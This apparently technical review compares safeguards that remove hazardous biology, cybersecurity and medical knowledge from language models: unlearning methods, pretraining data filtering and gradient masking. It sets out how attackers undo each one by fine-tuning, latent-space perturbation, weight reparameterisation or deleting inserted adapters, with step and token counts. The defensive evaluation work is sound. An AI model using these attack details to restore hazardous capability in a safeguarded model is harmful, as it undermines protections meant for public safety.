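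Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on four-fifths of the material and measured recovery on the remaining fifth, which was only about 41 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology. One biology question is worth about 3.4 points, so the difference between 29.7% and 26.4% is roughly one question. Results on two other models are better evidence of the method's advantage over CIR. It reduced average recovery in cybersecurity from 4.0 to 1.9 points on Gemma2-9B and from 13.7 to 7.4 points on Qwen3-8B.

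The researchers also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. They call this a strictly stronger threat, but it raised the minor-components model's cybersecurity score to only 28.7%, compared with 31.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. The scenario is also odd for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker who had the original model could use that instead.

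A more serious limitation is that the attack text did not contain the facts in the test. The experiment shows that learning some facts about a subject does not restore the others. A real attacker would try to find text that covers the missing facts, and the model might learn them much as it did in pretraining.

### Other recent claims

Yang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a method that penalises changes in the negative contributions, so that unlearning has to reduce the support for a fact instead of increasing the opposition to it. They erased facts about celebrities from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on 10% or 30% of those facts, and tested it on the rest. With RMU, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to 52.6% after retraining on 10% and to 75.5% after retraining on 30%. With the new method, it reached 14.8% and 14.3%. Accuracy on facts the model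 was meant to keep was 84.7%, down from 89.2%.

An existing method, negative preference optimisation, did nearly as well on the same test, scoring 18.3% and 18.8%. It treats forget-domain answers as responses to avoid. The new method outperformed it by a wider margin on a Qwen model, but the larger attack still brought back 29.4% there. Isolated facts about famous people are also easier to unlearn than a whole field of science, where knowing one fact helps a model infer another.

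Some unlearning methods rely on a component that an attacker could remove. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) insert matrices after selected layers to delete the directions that carry the unwanted knowledge. After five passes of fine-tuning on related biology topics, their model answered 38.3% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with at least 50.6% for competing methods. They call this projection irreversible because later layers cannot recover a deleted direction. But their training changes only the inserted matrices, not the original weights. If a developer published those matrices as separate components, anyone could delete them and restore the original model without fine-tuning.

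*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) has the same problem in a milder form. It stores its changes in a low-rank adapter, and the paper lists as an advantage that switching off the adapter leaves the original model intact. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers. For an open release, the developer would have to merge the adapter into the weights and keep the original weights private.

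BLADE (August 2026) trains the model to become uncertain about each forgotten token, stops once the uncertainty passes a threshold, and repairs general ability between rounds. On a test about invented authors, it cut the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.002, while a model that had never seen those authors assigned them 0.166. The much lower probability suggests that the BLADE-trained model is suppressing the answers, which would require it to retain some trace of them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that the method resists hostile prompts but degrades when an attacker fine-tunes the model on the forgotten data. They suspect that BLADE moves the weights only just far enough to hide the facts.

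### Beyond a few thousand steps

Whether any post-training method now survives more than a few thousand steps of fine-tuning depends on whose test one accepts. Minor component unlearning has a plausible claim to have done so. In its cybersecurity test, the attack made 100 passes over about 490 short sentences, which would be about 3,000 steps at a batch size of 16. The model's general ability was nearly intact, so a collapse in that ability does not explain the method's resistance to the attack.

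If each sentence had 30 tokens, the same attack used about 1.5 million tokens in total, or 0.5% of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. It also repeated the same sentences a hundred times, which teaches a model those sentences thoroughly and little else. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* likewise reports that its method weakened only slowly as the attack grew, but this result also comes from developers testing their own defence.

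Outside testers have found less resistance than such claims suggest, as they did with TAR, so the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues give for the best defences remain the safer estimate. There appears to be no independent result showing that a post-training method, used alone on a model that still works, withstands more than a few thousand steps of well-tuned fine-tuning on new text about the missing subject. An attack on the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' costs about $100 in computing per run, so testing the minor-components model with a range of learning rates would cost a few thousand dollars.

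## The Deep Ignorance experiment on biology knowledge

The best-known evidence that filtering withstands longer attacks than these comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They pretrained language models on data with most of the relevant biology removed, then tried to teach the models that biology. They released the paper in August 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Lee and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, but with models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

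### Models that differ only in their training data

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Each first trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text from about 410 million documents. It then trained on another 50 billion tokens during annealing, a late stage of pretraining with a refreshed learning rate and more specialised text. Half of the annealing tokens came from web pages, 23% from academic papers, 20% from instruction-following examples and 7% from Wikipedia.

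The researchers included more scientific material in the annealing data than the recipe they adapted called for, because they wanted an unfiltered baseline that scored well on WMDP-Bio. If the baseline had scored poorly, there would have been little biology knowledge for filtering to remove. They stopped training the baseline when it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and used their remaining compute to train filtered versions.

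The filter flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the test's subject. The strict version drops every flagged document, while the lenient version drops only those that a small text classifier also scores as relevant.

The model called Strong Filter went through the strict form in both stages, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Weak Filter went through the strict form in pretraining and the lenient form in annealing, where it lost 4.96% of the documents. The name undersells it a little, since the two models had identical pretraining data. (The team also trained other combinations of filter and stage.)

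The list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant documents in labelled test sets, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant, depending on the test set. Relevant documents are much rarer on the web than in those test sets, so most of what the strict filter removed from pretraining was probably harmless.

### What the filtered models knew before the attack

The table gives accuracy on the two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio and on general tests. Guessing would score 25% in both biology columns. The last column is the average score on MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning. In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of a scene.

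| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong Filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak Filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

These drops are too large to be sampling error. The gap between the baseline and Strong Filter is about six standard errors on the 1,076 cloze questions and a little over three on the 868 robust questions. The drops also don't depend on a single training run, since all four combinations of filter and stage scored between 34% and 37% on the robust subset and between 24% and 27% on cloze.

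The two biology columns give different estimates of how much knowledge is left. Strong Filter scores at chance on cloze but 10 points above chance on robust multiple choice. The baseline scores 18 points above chance on robust multiple choice, so by that measure the filter removed less than half of the baseline's above-chance performance.

Some of the remaining 10 points may come from patterns in the answer options. The robust subset still includes questions that one or two of the three screening models answered correctly from the options alone. The published totals imply that these models scored 27%, 29% and 34% on the subset this way. A filtered model that learned the same patterns could score above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing the subject. The other points may come from general biology knowledge, or from relevant text that the filter missed.

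General ability hardly changed. Strong Filter lost 1.7 points on MMLU, and Weak Filter lost almost nothing. Weak Filter had a higher average than the baseline, mostly because it scored 54.05% on LAMBADA against the baseline's 47.08%. Elsewhere in the paper the baseline's LAMBADA score is 51.87%, so the gap is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that they saw no net loss outside biology.

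Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered baseline, with and without latent adversarial training. It used circuit breaking because Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant of the methods they tested, and left out TAR as compute-intensive and delicate. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Biology scores were slightly lower with circuit breaking on multiple-choice questions and slightly lower with filtering on cloze questions. Both methods had minor effects on general ability.

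Filtering and circuit breaking also showed no clear difference against attacks through the prompt. Circuit breaking held up better when the attacker put example questions and answers in the prompt, while filtering held up better on average when a program searched for text that would draw out correct answers. These results give a company that keeps its weights private little reason to prefer one method over the other.

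### Teaching the missing biology

In the 10,000-step attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on a collection of 24,453 scientific papers that experts had chosen for the creators of WMDP-Bio. They ran the attack four times per model, updating every weight in two runs and using low-rank fine-tuning in the other two.

The attacker in this experiment had unusually good fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues point out in their companion article that the test questions came from the same body of papers as that data.

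Fine-tuning on biology text improved all the models' performance on WMDP-Bio. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of fine-tuning, but the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the baseline at the end of the attack. Filtering was the most resistant option on both versions of the test, even compared with circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. When the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology, the filtered models did not improve, while circuit breaking still failed.

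O'Brien and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of final scores. They count filtering as tamper-resistant if the model stays below the baseline after the attack. This standard is lenient, because a filtered model that had recovered nine-tenths of the missing knowledge would still meet it.

The comparison also depends on which baseline score is used. The attack improved the baseline too, so a filtered model could reach the baseline's original 43% and still trail its new score. The original score matters to someone trying to recover the removed knowledge. A lasting gap after both models are trained on the papers shows that pretraining on the subject gives an advantage that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cannot make up.

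The curves show the average of the four runs, with a band of one standard deviation. The runs include both full-parameter and low-rank fine-tuning, and an attacker would use whichever worked better, so the average somewhat overstates the models' resistance to the stronger form. The overstatement is larger if the two forms gave very different results.

### What "an order of magnitude" compares

The paper's headline claim is that filtering outperforms post-training safeguards by "over an order of magnitude", measured by the length of the attacks each withstood. Filtering withstood the full 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues say in one place that post-training safeguards withstood several hundred steps or fewer, and in another that they withstood a few dozen. Filtering therefore lasted about 10 to 50 times as long by the first figure and hundreds of times as long by the second, so "over an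 order of magnitude" is a cautious summary of either.

However, the shorter of the two lengths is roughly where post-training safeguards had failed, while the longer is where the researchers stopped fine-tuning. They did not report the step at which a filtered model reached the baseline's original score, if one did, so the experiment gives no value for the relearning cost C(filtered). The factor could be larger than ten if the filtered models would have resisted relearning well past 10,000 steps, or smaller if they had recovered most of the missing knowledge early and then improved slowly.

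The factor also doesn't measure how much less the filtered models knew at the end. One model can withstand an attack twenty times as long as another can and still score only a few points lower.

O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "is not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good text on the subject to be harder to get than the compute.

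### Practice with the test format

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not seem to explain the filtered models' low scores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the baseline and Weak Filter extra practice with the format, the gap between them on the robust subset barely changed, from 9.7 to 9.8 points.

The models had probably already had enough practice with multiple-choice questions, since annealing included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instruction-following data that contains many of them. Extra practice lowered MMLU scores by 2.1 points for the baseline and 3.2 for Weak Filter.

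This check addresses the gap between filtered and unfiltered models before the attack. During the attack, the models were trained on scientific papers rather than exam questions, so they had little opportunity to learn the exam format. Together, the check and the choice of training data make it likely that missing knowledge explains most of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, at least when the attacker uses fine-tuning.

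### The exception under multiple choice

Filtering was less resistant than circuit breaking to one of the tampering tests, a latent-space attack. The attacker adds a disturbance to the model's activations as it processes the prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a single disturbance that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then used the same disturbance on the rest of the test.

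This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, where filtering was less resistant than circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. It did not work as well on cloze questions, where filtering was the more resistant of the two.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because the thirty-two questions it was fitted to cover very little biology, and fitting to them cannot supply facts that a model never learned. If the disturbance had instead released knowledge that had leaked through the filter, cloze scores should have risen too. A trick such as preferring longer or more detailed options would not raise those scores, because cloze prompts don't include the options.

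But Deep Ignorance did not test the explanation directly, and cloze questions may be harder to attack because the model has to assign a high probability to the wording of an entire answer. One test would be to fit the disturbance to questions on another subject, such as history. If biology scores rose just as much, the gain would have nothing to do with biology.

The attack in this test was similar to those used in latent adversarial training, which helps explain why the model trained that way resisted it. Fine-tuning differed more from that training, and the same model resisted it less well than the filtered models did.

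### A weak baseline and a broad filter

The unfiltered baseline has little biology knowledge compared with similar models. The table compares it with three that other developers had released by early 2025.

| Model | Full WMDP-Bio | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline (6.9B) | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
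| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference between the baseline and the other models mainly to training length, since the other models saw far more text. On the robust subset, Llama 3.1 scores 21 points higher than the baseline, which scores only about 8 points higher than Strong Filter. (The baseline's score on this subset differs by up to 0.6 points between the paper's tables.) The experiment therefore measured the removal of a fairly small amount of knowledge.

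It is hard to predict how a better-trained model would behave. A filtered version of Llama 3.1 would need to improve more to match its unfiltered baseline, which would favour the defender. But it would also start with more knowledge of chemistry, cell biology and statistics, which might help it learn more from each paper. The experiment covered only one model size, so it provides no trend to extrapolate from.

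Strong Filter removed about 43 million documents over the two stages to keep the model from learning the contents of 24,453 papers. Its list of terms includes "bioinformatics" and "immune complexes", which are common in ordinary medical research. The filtered models may therefore have recovered slowly partly because they lacked the background to understand the attack papers. If so, some of their resistance came from removing related subjects that a developer might prefer to keep.

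A narrower filter would help test this. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model using a filter that removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, but did not include it in the attacks. If this model recovered much faster than Strong Filter, the breadth of the filter would matter a good deal. If it recovered at about the same rate, developers could get similar protection while removing less harmless knowledge.

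The filter also matched the test more closely than most developers could manage, because its terms came from the same collection of papers that the attack and the exam questions drew on. For a less well-catalogued subject, a developer would have to write a filter without knowing which facts an attacker would want.

The experiment also tested only text models that had not been trained to act as assistants, and it covered only one domain of hazardous knowledge. Filtered models could still answer questions about biology when an attacker supplied the relevant information in the prompt. Circuit breaking was the only family of post-training methods in the comparison, and it predates minor component unlearning, which nobody appears to have tested against an attack of this size.

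### A retest with a different attack

In their companion article, O'Brien and colleagues invited others to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than their results suggest. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the released baseline and Strong Filter models by fine-tuning them on WMDP-Bio questions instead of papers. They trained for 293 steps with four questions per step and set aside 100 questions for testing. They ran each attack three times, with the training questions in a different order each time.

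Without further changes, the filtered model did worse than the baseline on the test questions after the attack, as O'Brien and colleagues would have predicted. It scored 45.3%, compared with 60.0% for the baseline. It learned the training questions only slightly more slowly, typically needing 150 steps to get 60% of them right, compared with 125 for the baseline.

Rosati and colleagues then rewrote each model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form before attacking it. This kept the model's answers the same but could make fine-tuning change it faster or slower. The table gives their average results.

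| Model attacked | Training questions | Test questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Baseline, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strong Filter, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong Filter, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

With the faster form, Strong Filter learned as fast as the baseline, and the gap on test questions fell from 14.7 points to 6.0. The slower form made the baseline harder to fine-tune than Strong Filter, although the baseline's training data was unfiltered. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once one accounts for such changes. In their conclusion, they make the more restrained claim that removing information can still be useful but does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

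The more cautious claim is better supported. With 100 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and repeating the attack with the same questions does not reduce it. The true gap could easily be zero or twice the measured 6.0 points, and the slowed baseline's 2.6-point deficit against Strong Filter is weak evidence of a real difference. The difference in learning speed is more reliable, because the slowed baseline took at least 225 steps in every run, while Strong Filter took at most 175.

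The attack also gave the models many chances to learn the test's patterns. Rosati and colleagues used the full WMDP-Bio, on which some models score up to 55% without seeing the questions. A model that learned those patterns but no new biology could reach Strong Filter's score of 45.3%, or even its 54.0% in the faster form. Training on papers, which contain no answer options, is a better test of whether a model has relearned the subject.

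The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues tried a faster form of the filtered model but only a slower form of the baseline. An attacker would choose the fastest form of either model, and the baseline might have pulled ahead again if it had been tested in its fastest form. Rosati and colleagues' argument does show that a fair test has to search for the best form of each model, as well as the best learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues did not vary the form of the weights, so their results could overstate how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge.

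It is unclear whether the effect would last over a long attack. Rosati and colleagues used a basic optimizer with a fixed learning rate, and they note that other optimizers need separate analysis. An optimizer that adjusts its step size for each weight might cancel some of the difference between the forms. Their attack also ended after 1,172 examples, while the original ran for about 160,000.

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of the full 10,000-step attack. The closest studies are in medicine, where Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, trained and attacked their own filtered models.

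## Filtering medical tokens at increasing model size

*Deep Ignorance* filtered out whole documents and attacked models of only one size. In February 2026, Rathi and Radford published results for models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared document filtering with two methods that filter individual tokens. They also fine-tuned each model until it matched the unfiltered baseline. This measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to relearn the filtered material, which *Deep Ignorance* did not determine because it used a fixed budget.

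### Three ways to filter one sentence

Suppose an article about a bridge contains the sentence "The designer had diabetes, which damages the retina, and never saw the finished span." A document filter scores the article as a whole. It keeps the article because nearly all of it is about engineering, so the model trains on the medical fact. If the same sentence appeared in an article about diabetes, the filter would drop the whole article, including any information about bridges.

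Loss masking works on tokens instead. The classifier marks "diabetes, which damages the retina", and the training program ignores the loss on those tokens. The model isn't trained to predict them, but it still reads them as context for the words that follow, so it could learn that damage to the retina makes "never saw" more likely. Token removal prevents this by replacing each marked token with a placeholder, and it ignores the loss on the placeholders too. This leaves a less coherent sentence, in which the designer had something unnamed and never saw the span.

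Cases like the bridge article are common. The classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents in the training corpus. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so it also removed a lot of non-medical text. Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on models of 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

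### Finding the medical tokens

Training a token filter requires examples of medical and non-medical tokens, but nobody had labelled text token by token. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

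Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier on a sample of text that the autoencoder had labeled. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens that are flagged). The autoencoder's labels contain some errors, so the score measures agreement with the autoencoder more than it measures accuracy.

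### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained every model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The largest model was therefore trained on about 36 billion tokens. They then measured loss on medical research articles, on biology articles (a related subject that the filtering should preserve), and on papers from unrelated fields.

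A gap in loss is hard to interpret by itself. As *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out, bringing a loss down from 10 to 9 takes much less training than bringing it from 3 to 2. Both papers therefore convert losses into compute. If training a filtered model took compute *C*_f, and an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss with compute *C*_b, then

compute slowdown = *C*_f / *C*_b.

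A slowdown of 10 means that, for medicine, nine-tenths of the filtered model's training was wasted. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

We can turn these figures into model sizes. In compute-optimal training the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 then corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to one about 84 times smaller, with roughly 22 million. The larger figure is less secure, because the smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters and used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The 7,000 depends on how well even smaller baselines predict medical text. (The paper does list settings for a 13-million-parameter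 model, which would cover the range.)

The slowdown increased with model size for both document and token filtering. Filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

Results on exams were similar. After training on multiple-choice questions from other fields, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't fall noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. In free answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models often misinterpreted the words. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

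### Fine-tuning to parity with the baseline

A 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine a model learned in pretraining. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much of any resource, because the attacker trains directly on medical text and starts from a model that already knows English and a fair amount of biology.

To measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to undo the filtering, Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models on PubMed articles until the models matched the baseline's loss on medical text. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many.

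The paper's introduction gives filtering a tenfold advantage over unlearning. That figure fits token removal, but it is three times too high for loss masking and does not apply to ordinary document filtering, which is by far the simplest method to add to an existing pipeline. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues reported a tenfold advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with circuit breaking and used a fixed budget, so the two figures don't corroborate each other.

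Some details of the attack make the ratios less certain. Rathi and Radford searched learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001, and at two of the six sizes the selected rate was the highest they tried, so the attack might have worked faster at a higher rate. Their appendix lists one selected rate for each size, without separating the methods. A rate that suited one method better than another would distort the ratio between them.

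RMU may also have been at a disadvantage because Rathi and Radford used the same settings for it at every model size, including the length of the random vector and the weight on preserving other text. These settings might have suited some sizes better than others, and a developer defending a large model would tune them. RMU was the only unlearning method in the comparison.

### Cheaper as a share of pretraining

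Filtering causes a greater compute slowdown in larger models, which suggests that it becomes more effective with size. But Rathi and Radford also found that as models grew, attackers could undo each method with a smaller share of the original pretraining compute. This share fell fastest for RMU, so the gap between RMU and filtering widened.

These findings are compatible because a larger model is further behind its baseline when the attack begins but learns more from each medical article.

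The attack's share of compute also shrinks partly because larger models were pretrained on more tokens. Fine-tuning and pretraining use the same model, so the attack's share of compute equals its share of tokens. The largest model was pretrained on about thirty times as many tokens as the smallest, so the share would fall about thirtyfold even if an attacker needed the same number of medical articles at every size.

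Suppose the share shrinks with pretraining compute *C* as *C*^(−*β*). Pretraining tokens grow as *C*^(1/2) in compute-optimal training, so the number of fine-tuning tokens the attacker needs changes as

*C*^(1/2 − *β*).

Attacks on larger models take more text if *β* is below one half and less if it is above. Rathi and Radford's result implies that *β* is larger for RMU than for filtering. They present the trend as a graph and ratios, without fitted values of *β* or token counts, so it is hard to tell whether *β* is above or below one half for each method.

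Glarou and Jaggi do give token counts, from similar experiments at four model sizes. The table shows how many PubMed tokens each filtered model needed to reach the baseline's PubMed loss. Shares are in tokens per million pretraining tokens, calculated from the published counts and a training length of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Share | Token removal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
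| 113 million | 130,000 | 58 | 160,000 | 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 27 | 180,000 | 40 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 12 | 180,000 | 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 5 | 230,000 | 11 |

The shares fall steeply in both cases, as Rathi and Radford found, but the token counts hardly change. At larger sizes, undoing document filtering took slightly fewer tokens and undoing token removal took somewhat more. Calculated from only the smallest and largest models, *β* is about 0.56 for document filtering and 0.42 for token removal. The second value makes token removal look slightly better than it should, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others.

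These token counts are small. Assuming 5,000 tokens per article, 100,000 tokens is about 20 medical papers, which a single data-centre GPU could process in seconds. By this measure, document filtering gives a billion-parameter model very little protection against fine-tuning.

A model is unlikely to learn medicine from 20 papers, though. The unfiltered baseline had trained on web pages, so some of the drop in loss probably comes from learning how journal articles are written. Rathi and Radford's test has the same weakness, but they removed non-medical words from their medical test articles, which may have reduced it.

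### How the loss falls during the attack

Before the attack, the largest RMU model looked by far the worst at medicine. Its loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a loss of 11.5, so the RMU model was close to random guessing, even on commas and words like "the".

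Ignorance of medicine can't explain a loss that high, since someone who has never read a medical book can still guess many of the small words in one. The model trained with token removal has a loss of about 3.6, which is closer to what ignorance would produce.

Most of the RMU model's excess loss disappeared within a couple of steps of fine-tuning, or roughly 80,000 tokens, while the filtered models improved gradually and steadily. Glarou and Jaggi saw a similar pattern when they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data. Its loss fell steeply at first, then approached the curve of the filtered model without RMU.

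A developer who compared the models only before the attack would rank them in the wrong order, because the model with the highest medical loss was the easiest to restore. A sudden early drop in the curve is also a warning sign for testers, since it suggests that the safeguard was disrupting the model's predictions more than it was removing knowledge.

### Beyond 1.8 billion parameters

The ordering of the methods is the result most likely to hold for somewhat larger models. Rathi and Radford saw consistent trends over a 900-fold range of pretraining compute. Glarou and Jaggi independently found that token removal takes more fine-tuning to undo than document filtering, with the widest margin at their largest model size.

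At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's ratio at 1.03 billion was 2.2. The models differ in size by less than a factor of two, which seems too little to explain the whole gap, so the choice of optimizer, filter and test set probably matters as well. Since the ratio varies this much between two similar experiments, there is little reason to expect a factor of 13 to carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model.

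Such a model would also differ in how long it trained. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* saw about 80 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Rathi and Radford's largest model, and used nearly 60 times as much pretraining compute. Longer training exposes a model to more of whatever the filter missed. *Deep Ignorance* can't be placed on Rathi and Radford's curve as a check, because it didn't measure how much fine-tuning its attack needed to reach parity.

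The tokens a filter misses could matter a great deal. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, the slowdown dropped sharply with the first few extra errors and then levelled off. Medicine is an easy subject to label, and a filter for a less familiar subject would start with more errors. A developer can compensate for errors by lowering the classifier's threshold to remove more text. This worked in Rathi and Radford's tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, but it also raised the loss on everything else.

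Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently capable model could learn a forbidden subject from the few samples that slip through, or from examples it finds with a search tool while answering. The slowdown, which has so far grown with model size, would then start to shrink. They call for tests above 7 billion parameters. Until then, a developer of a larger model has reason to prefer token removal to document filtering, but cannot reliably estimate how much fine-tuning the filtering would withstand.

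## Methods between filtering and unlearning

A model can still learn from hazardous text that a filter misses, and filtering can't help a developer who has already finished pretraining. Two newer methods address these problems. In selective gradient masking, the developer trains on the hazardous text but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, then deletes those weights. In distillation after unlearning, the developer suppresses the hazardous knowledge in a finished model, then trains a new model to imitate it. Both methods involve training on hazardous text, but in tests on small models, both have produced models that relearn the hazardous knowledge about as slowly as filtered models do.

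### Confining a subject to a few weights

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks or scales some gradients depending on the training text, so that developers can choose which part of the network learns from which data.

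*Beyond Data Filtering* presents a version of this idea called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain. To remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, which the training program handles differently.

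| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For labelled biology text, the program keeps the gradient for the reserved weights and sets the gradient for all other weights to zero. For text that is clearly about something else, it switches the reserved weights off, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. It trains normally on unlabelled text, which can include biology that the classifier missed. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes whatever was stored in them.

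The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations instead of the weights. This also stops gradients from reaching earlier layers, which disrupts their training, and it still lets biology text change some of the weights that the developer keeps. When Shilov and colleagues ran that version on the same task, its final losses were similar to those of a filtered model that was only 20% of the way through training.

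### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained their models on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label each article. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only these articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model trained on all the articles. The researchers put a random tenth of the other articles in the group that switches the reserved weights off and left the rest unlabelled.

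They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered baseline's loss on unseen biology articles. They did the same to a copy of the baseline unlearned with RMU. The last column, calculated from the published figures, compares the biology tokens in each attack with the roughly 137 million in the training set.

| Model | Steps to parity | Biology tokens | Share of the biology in the training set |
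|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

Masking tied with strict filtering, and undoing masking took seven times as much biology text as undoing RMU. The attacker needed two-thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained. The training schedule comes to about 5.1 billion tokens, or 1.4 passes over the data. The baseline was therefore trained on about 188 million biology tokens, counting repeats, and the attack used about half that many.

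Glarou and Jaggi needed about 120,000 tokens to undo document filtering in a model of similar size, about 700 times fewer than undoing the weak filter took here. The most likely reason is that their attacker could gain on the baseline by learning the style of journal articles. The Wikipedia baseline had trained on the same kind of article that the test used, so an attacker could not gain on it this way. This experiment also could not have detected such a quick recovery, because each step used about 262,000 biology tokens, more than Glarou and Jaggi's entire attack.

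All the step counts in the table are multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers checked the loss at intervals. The gap between weak filtering and masking may therefore be no more than one interval. The gap between RMU and the other methods is much larger, but the paper lists only one group of settings for RMU, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. RMU withstood less than a sixth as much fine-tuning as document filtering here, compared with two-thirds as much in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

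### When the classifier misses things

Masking is more complex than filtering, so few developers would use it if it performed no better. Its main advantage is that it still works when the classifier misses part of the forget domain.

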